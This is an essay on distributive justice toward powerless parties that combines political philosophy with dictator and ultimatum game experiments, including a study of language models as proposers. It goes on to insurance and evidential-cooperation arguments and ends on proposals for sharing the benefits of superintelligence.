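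Nozick's main reply to egalitarians was that people make goods, and that goods come into the world already belonging to someone. He granted that the difference principle might be plausible if goods fell from heaven like manna, nobody had a special claim to them, and none would fall until everyone agreed on how to divide them. But he thought this was a poor model of an economy where most value comes from work, investment and invention.

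This is a strong argument against dividing all 100 units equally, but it doesn't show that C should get none of them. A and B need land to produce anything. Suppose we treat the land as another player, without which every group produces nothing. The land's Shapley value is then 43.3 units, A's is 33.3 and B's is 23.3. If all three people own the land equally, each gets 14.4 units for it, so A ends up with 47.8, B with 37.8 and C with 14.4. The null player axiom still applies, because C still adds nothing to production and receives the 14.4 units as a return on property.

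The amount depends heavily on how one values the land. Steiner would use its market value, which could be far lower than 43.3. If there were more good land than A and B could work, nobody would pay rent for any of it and C's third would be worthless. It's also hard to separate the value of a resource from the value of discovering how to use it. Oil was of little use before people learned to refine it, so a defender of Nozick could say that people created nearly all of its present value. Steiner could reply that the inventors of refining deserve to be paid for the invention, but that this doesn't explain why whoever happens to own an oil field should get the rest.

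Steiner seems to have the better argument about the value that remains after people have been paid for their work and ideas. Nobody created that value, so A can't object that C contributed nothing to it. Arriving first is a weak reason for A to keep all of it, especially if C hadn't been born yet.

How useful an equal claim is depends on who holds it. If everyone who will ever live has one, each person's share of a finite resource could be tiny. Steiner's list of holders is much shorter, because he held that having a right means being able to enforce or waive someone else's duty, which rules out infants and animals. His case for equal shares doesn't depend on this restriction, since adults did no more than infants to create the land.

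## How people treat recipients who cannot retaliate

An infant with an equal claim to the land still depends on adults to honour it. Whether they would is partly an empirical question, and experimental economists have studied how people behave in such a position by giving one person control over money that another wants.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested amount. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. Proposers in experiments offer slightly more than 40 per cent on average, and most often half, according to meta-analyses cited in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026). Two people who cared only about money, and knew this about each other, would instead settle on a split that left the responder with next to nothing.

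Some of this generosity may be prudence, because a responder who feels insulted can reject the offer and leave the proposer with nothing. Hume's weak creatures could never make anyone feel their resentment in this way. The dictator game removes this threat. One player, the dictator, decides the split, and the recipient has no bargaining power.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler were the first economists to run a dictator game, in 1986. They asked students to choose between splitting an imaginary $20 equally and keeping $18 of it, and three quarters chose the equal split. Forsythe and colleagues used real money and a wider range of options in 1994, and the average gift was about 20 per cent. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, reports that many later experiments found similar results, and that usually more than 60 per cent of dictators gave something. The veto therefore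 seems to account for about half of what responders get, although this is a rough estimate because it compares averages from different experiments.

### Weakening the veto

*Expectations and Fairness in a Modified Ultimatum Game* (Suleiman, 1996) links the ultimatum and dictator games with a number, delta, between 0 and 1. If the recipient rejects an offer, both players still receive that fraction of the amounts in the proposal. For example, if the proposer offers 20 of 100 units and delta is 0.5, rejection leaves the proposer with 40 and the recipient with 10. A delta of 0 gives the ultimatum game, and a delta of 1 gives the dictator game, because rejection then changes nothing.

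| Delta | Proposer's loss if the recipient rejects | Recipient's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Standard game theory makes the same prediction for every delta below 1, because rejecting always costs the recipient something, so a recipient who cares only about money accepts any positive offer. But Suleiman found that both players' behavior and beliefs changed systematically with delta.

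Fear of rejection would explain why offers fall as delta rises. Suppose recipients always accept 40 units but reject 20 half the time. A proposer who offers 40 keeps 60. One who offers 20 keeps 80 if the recipient accepts and 80 × delta if not, which averages 40 + 40 × delta. The low offer earns the proposer more on average when delta is above one half. When delta reaches 1, a selfish proposer has no reason to offer anything. A proposer who cared only about equality would offer 50 at every value of delta.

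In *Less power or powerless*, Handgraaf and colleagues (2008) varied the recipient's power in a modified ultimatum game and found a pattern that fits neither motive. Offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the proposer, as they would if proposers were exploiting their advantage, but rose again when recipients had no power at all.

Their explanation is that removing the veto changed how proposers saw the situation. When the recipient had a weak veto, proposers seem to have treated the offer as a move in a contest. When the recipient had no veto, proposers felt socially responsible, and this feeling statistically accounted for the higher offers. This analysis can't fully establish that the feeling caused the generosity, since people who had decided to give more might also have described themselves as more responsible.

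Recipients didn't expect offers to rise when they had no power. They preferred more power to less and expected it to bring them more, especially when the alternative was to have none. A recipient who could choose between a very weak veto and no veto would probably choose the weak one and end up with less. This doesn't mean anyone should give up a strong veto, because the rise is relative to offers made to recipients who had only a little power.

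Under Gauthier's rule, C's share shrinks smoothly to zero as C's contribution does. If Handgraaf and colleagues are right, people offer less as the recipient's leverage falls but offer more when the recipient has none, so C could do better with no leverage than with a little.

### A third player without a vote

In a dictator game, the dictator deals only with the recipient. C's situation differs in an important way because A must also deal with B, who has leverage.

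*Information, Strategic Behavior and Fairness in Ultimatum Bargaining* (Güth and van Damme, 1998) reports an experiment that resembles C's situation more closely. It adds an inactive third player, Z, to the ultimatum game. Player X proposes amounts for X, Y and Z, and Y accepts or rejects. If Y rejects, all three get nothing. Depending on the condition, Y learns all three amounts before deciding, only Y's own amount or only Z's. Everyone knows which condition applies.

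Proposers directed their offers to the player with the veto and left Z, the powerless player, a very small share, according to the summary in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (Agranov, Ali and colleagues, 2025). If proposers felt responsible for the powerless, we would expect them to look after Z in all three conditions. Responders rejected low offers to themselves, but not on Z's behalf.

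This is hard to reconcile with the higher offers to powerless recipients in Handgraaf and colleagues' experiment. Perhaps X treats the encounter as a negotiation again because Y has a veto, and so never comes to feel responsible for Z. Or X, having paid Y to agree, may regard the rest as X's own. Under either explanation, the powerless-recipient effect is least reliable in C's situation, where the powerful can bargain with each other.

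The responders' behaviour is also relevant to the model that Sugden discusses, in which workers punish anyone who neglects a vulnerable member. Y could have punished X for neglecting Z, but only by giving up Y's own money. The workers in the model save money when they punish, because they do it by withholding help, and they follow an established practice that strangers in a laboratory don't have.

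Agranov and colleagues ran an experiment in which the proposers had to work out for themselves who was weak. Three people divide a sum by majority vote. In the longest version, Alice proposes first, then Bob if she fails, then Carol, and if all three proposals fail, each receives a default payment. Suppose they are dividing 100 units and the defaults are 20 for Alice, 30 for Bob and 50 for Carol. Carol is in the weakest position when Alice proposes, even though she has the largest default. In the last round, Carol would offer Alice 20 for her vote, keep 80 and leave Bob with nothing. Bob can foresee this, so in the second round he would offer Alice 20 and leave Carol with nothing. Carol therefore expects nothing if Alice's proposal fails, and in theory Alice can keep all 100 units with Carol's support.

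Students at the California Institute of Technology exploited weak partners when they could easily identify them. In one-round games, 86 per cent of their proposals gave a worthwhile share (at least 5 per cent of the total) to just one other player. That player was always the weaker one, and the proposer kept 77 per cent on average. Only 9 per cent of these offers split the money about equally between the proposer and the chosen player. In three-round games with a clear weak partner, proposers who chose that partner kept just over half, and 62 per cent of those offers were equal. At the University of California, Irvine, 90 per cent of such offers in comparable games were equal.

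When the game was too complicated for people to tell who was weak, voters began to care whether a proposal was fair. Given how they voted, offering one partner an equal share was close to the proposer's best option, so the proposers had not simply become kinder.

These equal splits did little for the third player. At Caltech, 77 per cent of proposals in the three-round games still left one person with less than 5 per cent. Two thirds of the rest, or about 15 per cent of all proposals, gave everyone roughly equal shares. Uncertainty about power helps people who might turn out to have some, but C would gain little from it because C obviously has none.

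### Giving when taking is allowed

In most dictator games, the worst thing a dictator can do is keep the extra money the experimenter provided. List changed this in an experiment with students at the University of Maryland. In the standard version, each player had $5, and the dictator had another $5 and could give any part of it to the recipient. In the second version, the dictator could also take $1 from the recipient, and in the third, the dictator could take all $5. The fourth version was the same as the third, except that both players first earned their money by sorting post for a charity for half an hour.

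| Version | Dictators who gave | Average transfer to the recipient | Recipient's average final amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving only | 71% | $1.33 | $6.33 |
| Could take $1 | 35% | $0.33 | $5.33 |
| Could take $5 | 10% | −$2.48 | $2.52 |
| Could take $5, earned money | 6% | −$1.00 | $4.00 |

Adding the option to take a dollar from the recipient halved the proportion of dictators who gave, even though they could make the same gifts in every version. If they gave because they wanted the recipient to have more, the chance to take shouldn't have stopped them.

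In the third version, at least half of the dictators took $4.50 or more of the recipient's $5, leaving 50 cents or less. Recipients kept about half of their money on average only because other dictators took much less or nothing, so the average is a poor guide to what any one recipient could count on.

The version with earned money is closest to C's case, because A and B produced the units that they are dividing. Only 3 of the 47 dictators gave anything, but 31 left the recipient's money alone. Most people thus behaved as if they accepted something like Gauthier's proviso. They would probably let C keep 5 units found on a beach, but give C nothing if C had none. (Recipients had also earned their $5, which may have protected it better than finding it would have.)

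Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, reports three similar experiments, run before List's. In the first, 6 of 26 dictators gave when they could only give, compared with 1 of 29 when they could also take. In the second, the numbers were 23 of 33 and 15 of 32, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. In the third, dictators had £10 and recipients had £5. When dictators could only give, 17 of 31 did so. When they could only take, 5 of 29 left the recipient's money alone. Bardsley estimates that about 69 per cent of the people who gave in this experiment would have taken money if doing nothing had been the kindest option.

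Engel (2011) reported in *Dictator games*, a meta-analysis, that letting dictators take from recipients had no statistically significant effect on giving. Zhang and Ortmann re-examined his analysis in 2014 and found it robust in general, but concluded that he had coded the option to take wrongly. In their replications, this option reduced giving by a substantial and statistically significant amount.

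Dictators may behave badly because the game is unlike ordinary life, where people usually ask for help before anyone gives it. In *Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out*, Abraham and Krčál (2026) let some recipients choose whether to enter the game or stay out and keep their €5. Letting dictators take money as well as give it reduced the proportion who gave from 64 to 42 per cent when recipients had no choice about entering, but only from 50 to 43 per cent when they did. Abraham and Krčál conclude that their version may measure altruism more reliably.

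Their evidence for this is thin. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant, and the average transfer fell at least as sharply when recipients could opt out (from 41.7 to −8.1 experimental units) as when they couldn't (from 31.8 to −5.9). Dictators who could take from recipients treated those who had chosen to be at their mercy no better than those put there at random. This suggests that choosing to be vulnerable isn't enough to make other people feel responsible.

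### Negotiations and donations

People who divide money between themselves and others have an interest in the result, so the opinions of outsiders may be a better guide to what people think is right.

Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, asked third parties which split of a fixed amount would be morally best when one side had an advantage. In the first study, the two sides were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation. In the second, they could trade with someone else instead. In both studies, the third parties overwhelmingly favoured the side with the advantage, and standard bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. For example, if two people are dividing 100 units and one of them could get 60 from another trader, Nash's solution gives that person 80 and the other 20.

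In a donation setting, the judgments reversed and reflected egalitarian or redistributive concerns. Roberts-Gaal and colleagues conclude that people consider bargaining power relevant only when the interaction works like a bargain.

This could explain why both sides in the philosophical debate find their view natural. Many people would accept that C gets little, as Gauthier did, if A, B and C are negotiating over 100 units. The same people may think that C should come first if A and B have the 100 units and are deciding how much to give away. Gauthier and his critics disagree about which description is right, and the experiments don't settle it, though it seems odd to call it a negotiation when C has nothing to negotiate with.

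### Language models as proposers

Language models have learned from human writing, which includes a great deal about fairness, but companies also want to use them as negotiators. Araujo and Uhlig tested six models in the ultimatum game. They told each model either that it had a sum between $10 and $10,000 to divide or that it was advising a person who had one. The other player was either a human or another AI. They repeated each combination at least 50 times, and the models had no memory of earlier rounds.

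| Model | Average share offered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% |

Human proposers would rank about third on this list. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the very high offers come from training models to be helpful and polite, and describe this as a possible over-correction, but they don't test that explanation directly.

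Each model's offers varied with the situation, which the averages don't show. According to Araujo and Uhlig's regressions, Llama 3.3 would give away essentially all of $10 when playing for itself against another AI. When advising a person who was playing against an AI, it would recommend giving away only about 10 per cent, or about 25 per cent if the other player was also human. Four of the six models also offered a smaller share as the stakes rose. Llama 3.2's offers fell from about 83 per cent at $10 to about 44 per cent at $10,000.

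These offers probably do not measure generosity. A language model has no obvious use for $10, so it loses nothing by giving the money away, whereas its advice affects a person who can spend it. If so, the advice is more informative, and it was often much less generous. GPT-5 mini recommended that people offer other people about 3.5 per cent of $10.

The responder could also reject the offer in every case, so the results don't show how these models would treat someone powerless. A high offer might reflect concern for the other player or an expectation that people turn down low ones. Running the same prompts with the veto removed, and with intermediate values of delta, would directly test whether a model's offers rise at zero power, as people's did. Araujo and Uhlig mention that Mei and colleagues (2024) and Cook and colleagues (2025) have studied models in the dictator game, which removes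 the veto but doesn't compare weak recipients with powerless ones. Five of the six models were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about how a far more capable AI would treat people.

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), people bargained over several rounds with a human or with an agent based on GPT, and they offered more to humans. They didn't offer the agent significantly more even when its earnings could go to another participant, which counts against the explanation that they offered it less because it had no interests to consider. Fu and colleagues suggest that the advantage of making the first offer may have outweighed any concern for the person who stood to benefit.

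### From what people do to what they owe

Philosophers working on distributive justice tend to focus more on what people should do than on what they do, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology*. The experiments could still matter to them if people give to the powerless because they believe they ought to, but people might give for other reasons.

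One explanation is that the experiment itself prompts people to give. Someone in authority has handed the dictator some money and asked whether she would like to share it. If her only options are to give or to do nothing, she may well conclude that the experiment is about giving and try to be a good participant. Bardsley thinks his results favour this explanation. His dictators were anonymous to the recipients and to the experimenter, so they had little reason to worry about their reputations. He also points out that anyone can post cash to a stranger from the telephone directory, but few people, if any, do.

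Bardsley considers another explanation, in which people judge how kind an action is by comparing it with the alternatives. Taking £1 seems kind if one could have taken £3, and giving nothing seems mean if the only other options were to give. People's kindness would then be genuine but not very useful to C, because the more harm A could do to C, the less A would have to do for C in order to feel generous.

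Some people may also care more about seeming fair than about being fair. Bardsley describes an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which dictators chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for the other person, or $5 for each. In one variant, they didn't know whether taking the $6 would leave the other person with $1 or $5, but could find out for free. Few did, and most took the $6. Someone who cared mainly about how the other person fared would have checked. A wish to seem fair can't fully explain Bardsley's own results, because his dictators knew exactly what they were taking and from whom.

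The stakes in these experiments were also very small. Giving up $1.33 of a windfall doesn't show whether A and B would give C 10 of their 100 units every year for life. But nobody in the laboratory needed the money, and people who won't give a fellow student another dollar might still feed someone who is starving. These experiments could therefore make people look either more or less generous than they are.

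List accepts that people are often generous outside the laboratory, and suggests this happens when a situation makes them responsible for someone, such as an old lady crossing the street. This fits well with Handgraaf and colleagues' explanation for why offers rose when recipients had no power. It also suggests that calling dictators' gifts an artefact goes slightly too far, because a norm of looking after people in one's charge is real even if an experimenter can make it appear or disappear by changing the options. But the norm protects C only while someone regards C as their responsibility.

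Even if all the giving were sincere, it would be better evidence for giving C a positive weight than for guaranteeing C a floor. In List's standard version, 7 of the 24 dictators gave nothing. A floor has to protect people who would depend on dictators like those seven, and an average gift of $1.33 does nothing for them. The student groups that chose a floor behind a veil of ignorance were at least choosing a rule that applied to everyone.

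Whether people's convictions count as evidence about justice is a separate question. Critics of Gauthier rely on such convictions when they reject his theory for excluding disabled people, and it's hard to see how anyone could assess a theory of justice without them. But a conviction is weaker evidence if it changes for morally irrelevant reasons, and the reversal between negotiations and donations looks suspicious for that reason. A defender of the third parties could say that the difference is relevant, because people who enter a negotiation accept that each side will press its advantage. If so, the third parties' judgment about donations, rather than negotiations, applies to C, who never agreed to negotiate and would have had no reason to.

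The popularity of a moral belief is weak evidence by itself that the belief is right. The colonists Hume describes could have largely agreed that they owed native peoples no justice, but that belief let them keep what they had taken. Self-interest is a less likely explanation for the belief that powerless people are owed a share, because anyone who had to provide the share would be giving something up.

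## Sharing with the weak as insurance against the stronger

Helping the powerless could serve the helper's interests if the helper might one day be powerless too. One argument for this starts from a bargaining rule that seems to offer the weak very little. In *Gains from trade: Slug versus Galaxy* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined a republic that rules a galaxy and a slug that may own a single leaf. If a rule counted their preferences equally, a large part of the galaxy's output would go to pleasing the slug. Armstrong thought the powerful party would never accept that, so he looked for a rule that reflects power.

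Under his rule, each party's weight depends on how much it would gain by controlling the other's decisions. Each party's score is 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at what it would get if it had that control. The two choose the outcome with the highest total score. The republic could gain only a leaf from controlling the slug, so one leaf raises its score from 0 to 1, while the slug would need a galaxy for the same increase.

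Suppose A has 95 units, C has the 5 units from the beach, and utility is linear. A could gain 5 units by controlling C, so each unit adds 1/5 to A's score. C could gain 95, so each unit adds only 1/95 to C's. The total score is highest when A has everything, so C loses even the 5 units it would have kept without an agreement.

### Losing everything by a small margin

Commenters on Armstrong's post pointed out that the gap in power can be small. If A has 51 units and B has 49, each unit adds 1/49 to A's score and 1/51 to B's, so A gets all 100. If B had 52 units instead, B would get everything. Suppose that before they bargain, someone offers A one extra unit on condition that B gets five. Both would be richer, but A would have 52 and B would have 54, so B would get everything when they bargained, and A should therefore refuse the offer.

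The rule can also reward a party for not wanting much. Suppose A and B have 50 units each, and B values each unit between 50 and 95 only a ninth as much as each of its first 50, and units beyond 95 not at all. B has little to gain from controlling A, so the rule magnifies B's small gains and leaves B with 95 units and A with 5.

Armstrong replied that linear utility is unrealistic, and that with more varied preferences either party may end up better off. The slug would keep its leaf if losing it mattered more to the slug than gaining all the leaves in the galaxy. That could be true of a starving slug, but the condition is hard to meet.

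He also argued that the rule is a good bet for agents who don't know whom they will meet. A rival rule, named after the economists Kalai and Smorodinsky, uses the same scales but gives both parties the same score. Armstrong's rule maximises the total score, so someone with an equal chance of being in either position would expect to score at least as much under it. But a point on A's scale isn't worth the same as a point on C's. When A takes C's 5 units, A's score rises by 1 and C's falls by about 0.05, so the total rises by about 0.95. Someone with an equal chance of being A or C would still gain nothing on average, because they would be as likely to lose the 5 units as to gain them.

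Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, rejects Armstrong's rule because it can leave a party worse off than it would be without an agreement, and a party that expects to lose won't join. He adds that every efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so maximising a sum is not a particular reason to favour Armstrong's rule.

### What the insurance is worth

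A simpler argument for sparing the weak starts from an agent's uncertainty about whom it will meet. Suppose C is at A's mercy, and A may one day be at the mercy of a much stronger agent, D. If sparing C makes D more likely to spare A, then whatever A leaves for C works like an insurance premium.

Let s be the fraction of its resources that A gives up by following a rule of sparing the weak. Let q be the chance that A ends up at a stronger agent's mercy, and r the amount by which following the rule raises A's chance of being spared. Let v be the value A would then keep, as a fraction of what it has now. A pays s for certain and gains v with an extra probability of q × r, so the rule pays if

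s < q × r × v.

If q and r are both 1 per cent and v is one thousandth, the limit is one ten-millionth. Nobody knows the real values, but a few combinations show how much the limit depends on them.

| q | r | v | Largest s worth paying | Units out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.001 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 10 |

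The second row could describe an agent with the same prospects as the first but a different attitude to resources. D leaves it a tenth of a unit in both cases, but it values that tenth half as much as its present 100 units, perhaps because a tenth is enough to survive on. A floor of 10 units is worthwhile only with figures like those in the last row, and few powerful agents would think they had an even chance of ending up at someone else's mercy. Still, a tiny fraction of a huge amount can be plenty for C. For example, one ten-millionth of a galaxy of 100 billion stars is 10,000 stars.

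The inequality treats v as fixed, but if D follows the same rule as A, what D leaves for A depends on s. Suppose D has K times A's resources and gives the fraction s to A alone. Then v is s × K, so s cancels out of the inequality, and the rule is worthwhile for A if q × r × K is greater than 1. If q and r are each 1 per cent, D must have more than 10,000 times as much as A. If D has less, no fraction is worth giving, and if D has more, A would want the fraction to be as high as possible. So with linear utility, the argument gives no reason to choose a modest share for C.

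The weakest part of the argument is r, because it's not obvious why A's treatment of C should affect what D does. D might find out how A behaved and reward A for it, but A could hide the evidence, and D gains nothing by rewarding an agent that can't repay it. D would need its own reason to reward A, such as fear of an even stronger agent. If D knows that nobody is stronger, it has no such reason. A knows this, so it can't expect D to spare it and has no reason to spare C. The argument therefore works only if the agents near the top are unsure of their rank.

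### Cooperation without contact

A's choice could also matter to A as evidence of what D will do. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) develops this idea from a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people each receive a letter asking them to reply with "cooperate" or "defect". Cooperating gives each of the other 19 people $2, and defecting gives the sender $5. They can't communicate, and each cares only about their own money. Whatever the others do, defecting earns the sender $5 more than cooperating. But each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects.

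Hofstadter also says in the letter that he chose the participants because they think alike. In that case, a participant's own decision to send C is evidence of what the others will probably send. If sending C raises by p the probability that each of the others sends C, it brings an expected 19 × $2 × p = $38p, which is more than $5 when p is above about 13 per cent. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality.

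Not everyone accepts this reasoning. Under evidential decision theory, people should count what their choice indicates about other people's choices, but standard causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and one letter can't change the other 19. On the causal view, r is zero unless A's treatment of C influences D.

On Earth, superrationality makes little difference even for those who accept it because, as Oesterheld notes, we usually have better evidence of how others will behave than our own decisions. He thinks, though, that the universe is probably so large that it contains many distant agents who reason as we do but have different goals. Some of them care about what happens here, and we care about what happens there. Suppose someone who cares only about reducing suffering lives where little of it remains. She could achieve either 1 more unit of her own goal or 100 units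 for distant agents who value art and knowledge. Choosing the second would be evidence that agents in a similar position elsewhere will help reduce suffering when they can do so at little loss to their own goals. This idea is now known as evidential cooperation in large worlds.

Most important for C, Oesterheld doesn't require reciprocity. He argues that we should help superrational agents who can't help us, because our decisions may be correlated with those of agents who can help us but whom we can't help. A can therefore have a reason to help C even though C has nothing to offer, as long as A's decision about C resembles D's decision about A.

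Treutlein shows that, under certain conditions, cooperators reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. C could have a positive weight in that sum and still receive no resources, as happened in the utilitarian case.

Cooperation also becomes less valuable when the other side is unlikely to exist. In one of Treutlein's toy models, two kinds of agents can spend resources on their own goals or on each other's, with square-root returns. The gains from trade fall roughly with the square of an agent's estimate of the proportion of the other kind. Halving the estimate cuts the gains to about a quarter, because each side gives less and is less likely to receive anything. If insurance works the same way, a low q will tend to lower v too.

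Acausal trade is a more general version of the same idea, in which agents who can't communicate reach an agreement by modelling each other's reasoning. Treutlein thinks probably only superhuman AI systems could do this. If C can't model anyone, C can't take part in such a trade, but others could still trade over how C is treated. Suppose D cares about beings like C, and A loses 0.1 units by sparing C. If D would put 5 units toward A's goals in return, A gains by sparing C as long as this raises the probability of D's contribution by more than 2 percentage points. C then depends on someone with leverage who happens to care, as C did when B was C's mother.

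### Trading from unequal positions

The donation game is symmetrical, but A and D are in very different positions. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden works out when agents in unequal positions can both expect to gain. In one of his examples, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount of money. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each thinks that going along with the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to do the same, an influence of 0.5. If Bob's part of the deal is to send $2.33, Alice expects to gain 0.5 × $2.33 − $1, and Bob expects to gain 0.5 × $5 − $2.33, both about 17 cents.

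More generally, if one of them can adjust how much to give, a deal that benefits both exists when

Alice's influence × Bob's influence × (Bob's gain / Alice's cost) × (Alice's gain / Bob's cost) > 1.

Here the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. If each had an influence of 0.4, the product would be 0.8, and no deal would work. If C takes Bob's place, the product is zero because C can't benefit Alice, however closely their decisions match. So C can benefit only through a chain in which A helps C and D helps A.

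A large universe makes deals easier. In another of Finnveden's examples, Alice cares only about paperclips and Bob only about staples. A paperclip costs Alice $6 and a staple costs her $1, while either costs Bob $6. By giving up one paperclip, Alice can make six staples. With influences of 0.1, the product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, which is far too low. But suppose there are vast numbers of agents like Alice and like Bob, each with an influence of 0.2 on others of its own kind. Nearly all the loss to Alice's goal now comes from other paperclip makers who also follow the deal, and her choice makes each of them only 20 percentage points more likely to do so. Dividing each influence of 0.1 by 0.2 gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

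The same adjustment changes the insurance inequality. If r* is A's influence on other agents with A's goals in A's position, the rule pays when

s < q × (r / r*) × v.

With the original figures and an r* of 2 per cent, the limit rises from one ten-millionth to five millionths. This applies only if A wants its goals to succeed everywhere, because an agent that mainly wants to stay alive gains nothing when D's counterpart spares someone in a distant galaxy.

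### Do unlike agents decide alike?

Whether sharing works as insurance depends on how A's influence over stronger agents compares with its influence over agents like itself. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* says that the connection between two agents' decisions weakens as the agents differ more in important ways. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents' decisions are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. If paperclip makers and staple makers each had an influence of 0.02 on the other instead of 0.1, the product would fall from 1.5 to 0.06. The deal needs an influence of at least about 0.08.

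Oesterheld thinks agents with different values can still be correlated in whether they decide to cooperate. Finnveden suggests how this might happen. If A decides to follow an abstract procedure for finding deals that benefit everyone involved, other agents may adopt it for the same reasons, because those reasons don't involve A's values or circumstances. But he acknowledges that agents could look for procedures that benefit them more, and a procedure for cooperating only with one's own kind is just as abstract.

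DiGiovanni's objection seems especially serious for insurance, because D differs from A in power as well as values. A's decision about C resembles D's decision about A, but D may have good evidence that nobody stronger exists. The more A knows about D, the less evidence A's decision adds about what D will do. Insurance is therefore most plausible when A knows nothing about D, which is also when r is hardest to estimate.

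Agents can't check whether others comply, but this is less of a problem than it seems. According to *Evidential cooperation in large worlds*, agents usually want to verify each other's cooperation in classic acausal trade, but not in evidential cooperation. If A secretly breaks the rule, that is evidence that D will break it too, so A can't expect to profit from cheating. This reasoning holds only if their choices really are correlated. An agent that overestimates the correlation will keep sharing with weaker agents for protection it doesn't have, and it will never observe anything in distant galaxies that corrects the mistake.

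### Alliances that leave out the weak

Even if strong agents cooperate with each other, they may not include C. Treutlein gives an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 each have three options: produce 3 units of utility for themselves alone, 2.5 for each of players 1 and 2, or 2 for each of the three players. Player 3 can produce 3 for itself or 0.5 for each of the others.

| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
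|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works alone | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nash's solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate without 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Nash's solution gives the most to the player who contributes least, but players 1 and 2 do better by leaving together. Player 3 then gets only what it can make alone, which for C would be nothing. A and B could leave C out of the earlier bargain in the same way. They could do this even at a distance, since each can adopt a policy of helping only those who can help.

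Finnveden describes a worse case, in which cooperation harms the weakest player. Two players can each press a button that costs the presser $1, costs a third player $1 and gives the other presser $3. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player can pay $1 to give each of the other two $1. If all three do their part and share the money, they have only $3 between them, which isn't enough to leave the first two with $2 each and the third with no loss. Finnveden thinks the first two will probably cooperate at the third's expense.

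A similar problem affects A's choice of rule. A wants D to spare it, but D could do that by sparing every agent that can reason about superrationality, rather than all the weak. If A's choice is evidence that D will adopt that narrower rule, A gets its insurance without leaving anything for infants or animals. Oesterheld likewise describes the beneficiaries of superrational cooperation as other superrationalists.

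The best reply is that D may set the threshold higher. If D is as far above A as A is above C, the abilities that A is proud of may not impress D. A rule based on the size of the gap would treat A and C alike, so A could not adopt a version that protected only itself. This gives A some reason to choose a generous rule, but A should discount the value of the insurance because D might still set the threshold just below A.

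### Owed to C, or paid to D?

It may not matter much to C why A leaves the 10 units alone. Insurance could help sustain a practice of sparing the weak, as self-interest does among Sugden's workers. It might also persuade an agent whom no moral argument would persuade.

But the guarantee would last only as long as A worried about a stronger agent. If A learned that none existed, q would fall to zero and A would have no reason to give C anything. Oesterheld favours "updateless" decision-making, in which agents follow the policy they would have chosen before learning such facts. This resembles Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Rawls removes information to make the choice fair, whereas an updateless agent uses whatever odds it would have given beforehand. Treutlein points out that such an agent would still refuse a compromise that looked like a loss at those odds. If A originally thought it had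 almost no chance of being as weak as C, it would give C's interests almost no weight.

The insurance argument also misdescribes what A does if it lets C starve. The argument implies that A has taken a bad risk, and may have let down other agents who reason as it does, but has not wronged C. Gauthier would have accepted that conclusion. Anyone who thinks C has a claim against A, even if it is certain that no agent will ever be stronger than A, needs a reason that has to do with C.

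## Reserving a fraction for everyone in a world of superintelligent systems

One reason concerning C is that A's projects can put C's life at risk. Some writers think everyone would be in this position if a company or government built a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all intellectual work. Whoever controlled it could have enormous wealth and not need anyone else's cooperation. These writers have therefore proposed rules for dividing the benefits in advance.

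### Counting every living person

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal programmers should give a superintelligent AI if they could make it pursue any goal. He answered that it should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B. The AI would estimate such wishes for everyone alive, whatever their power, and act where those wishes agreed strongly enough.

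He argued for counting everyone partly on grounds of fairness. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagined members of al-Qaeda writing the AI and asked what advice he would want them to follow. Each side would ignore advice to favour the other's values, but could sensibly ask the other to include the whole world. The test works somewhat like a veil of ignorance, because nobody may single themselves out in the rule.

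Yudkowsky also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the design. Suppose A and B lead rival AI projects. If the first to finish gets 100 units and the other gets nothing, each has a reason to cut corners or sabotage the other. If either AI would give each of them 50 units, neither gains by finishing first.

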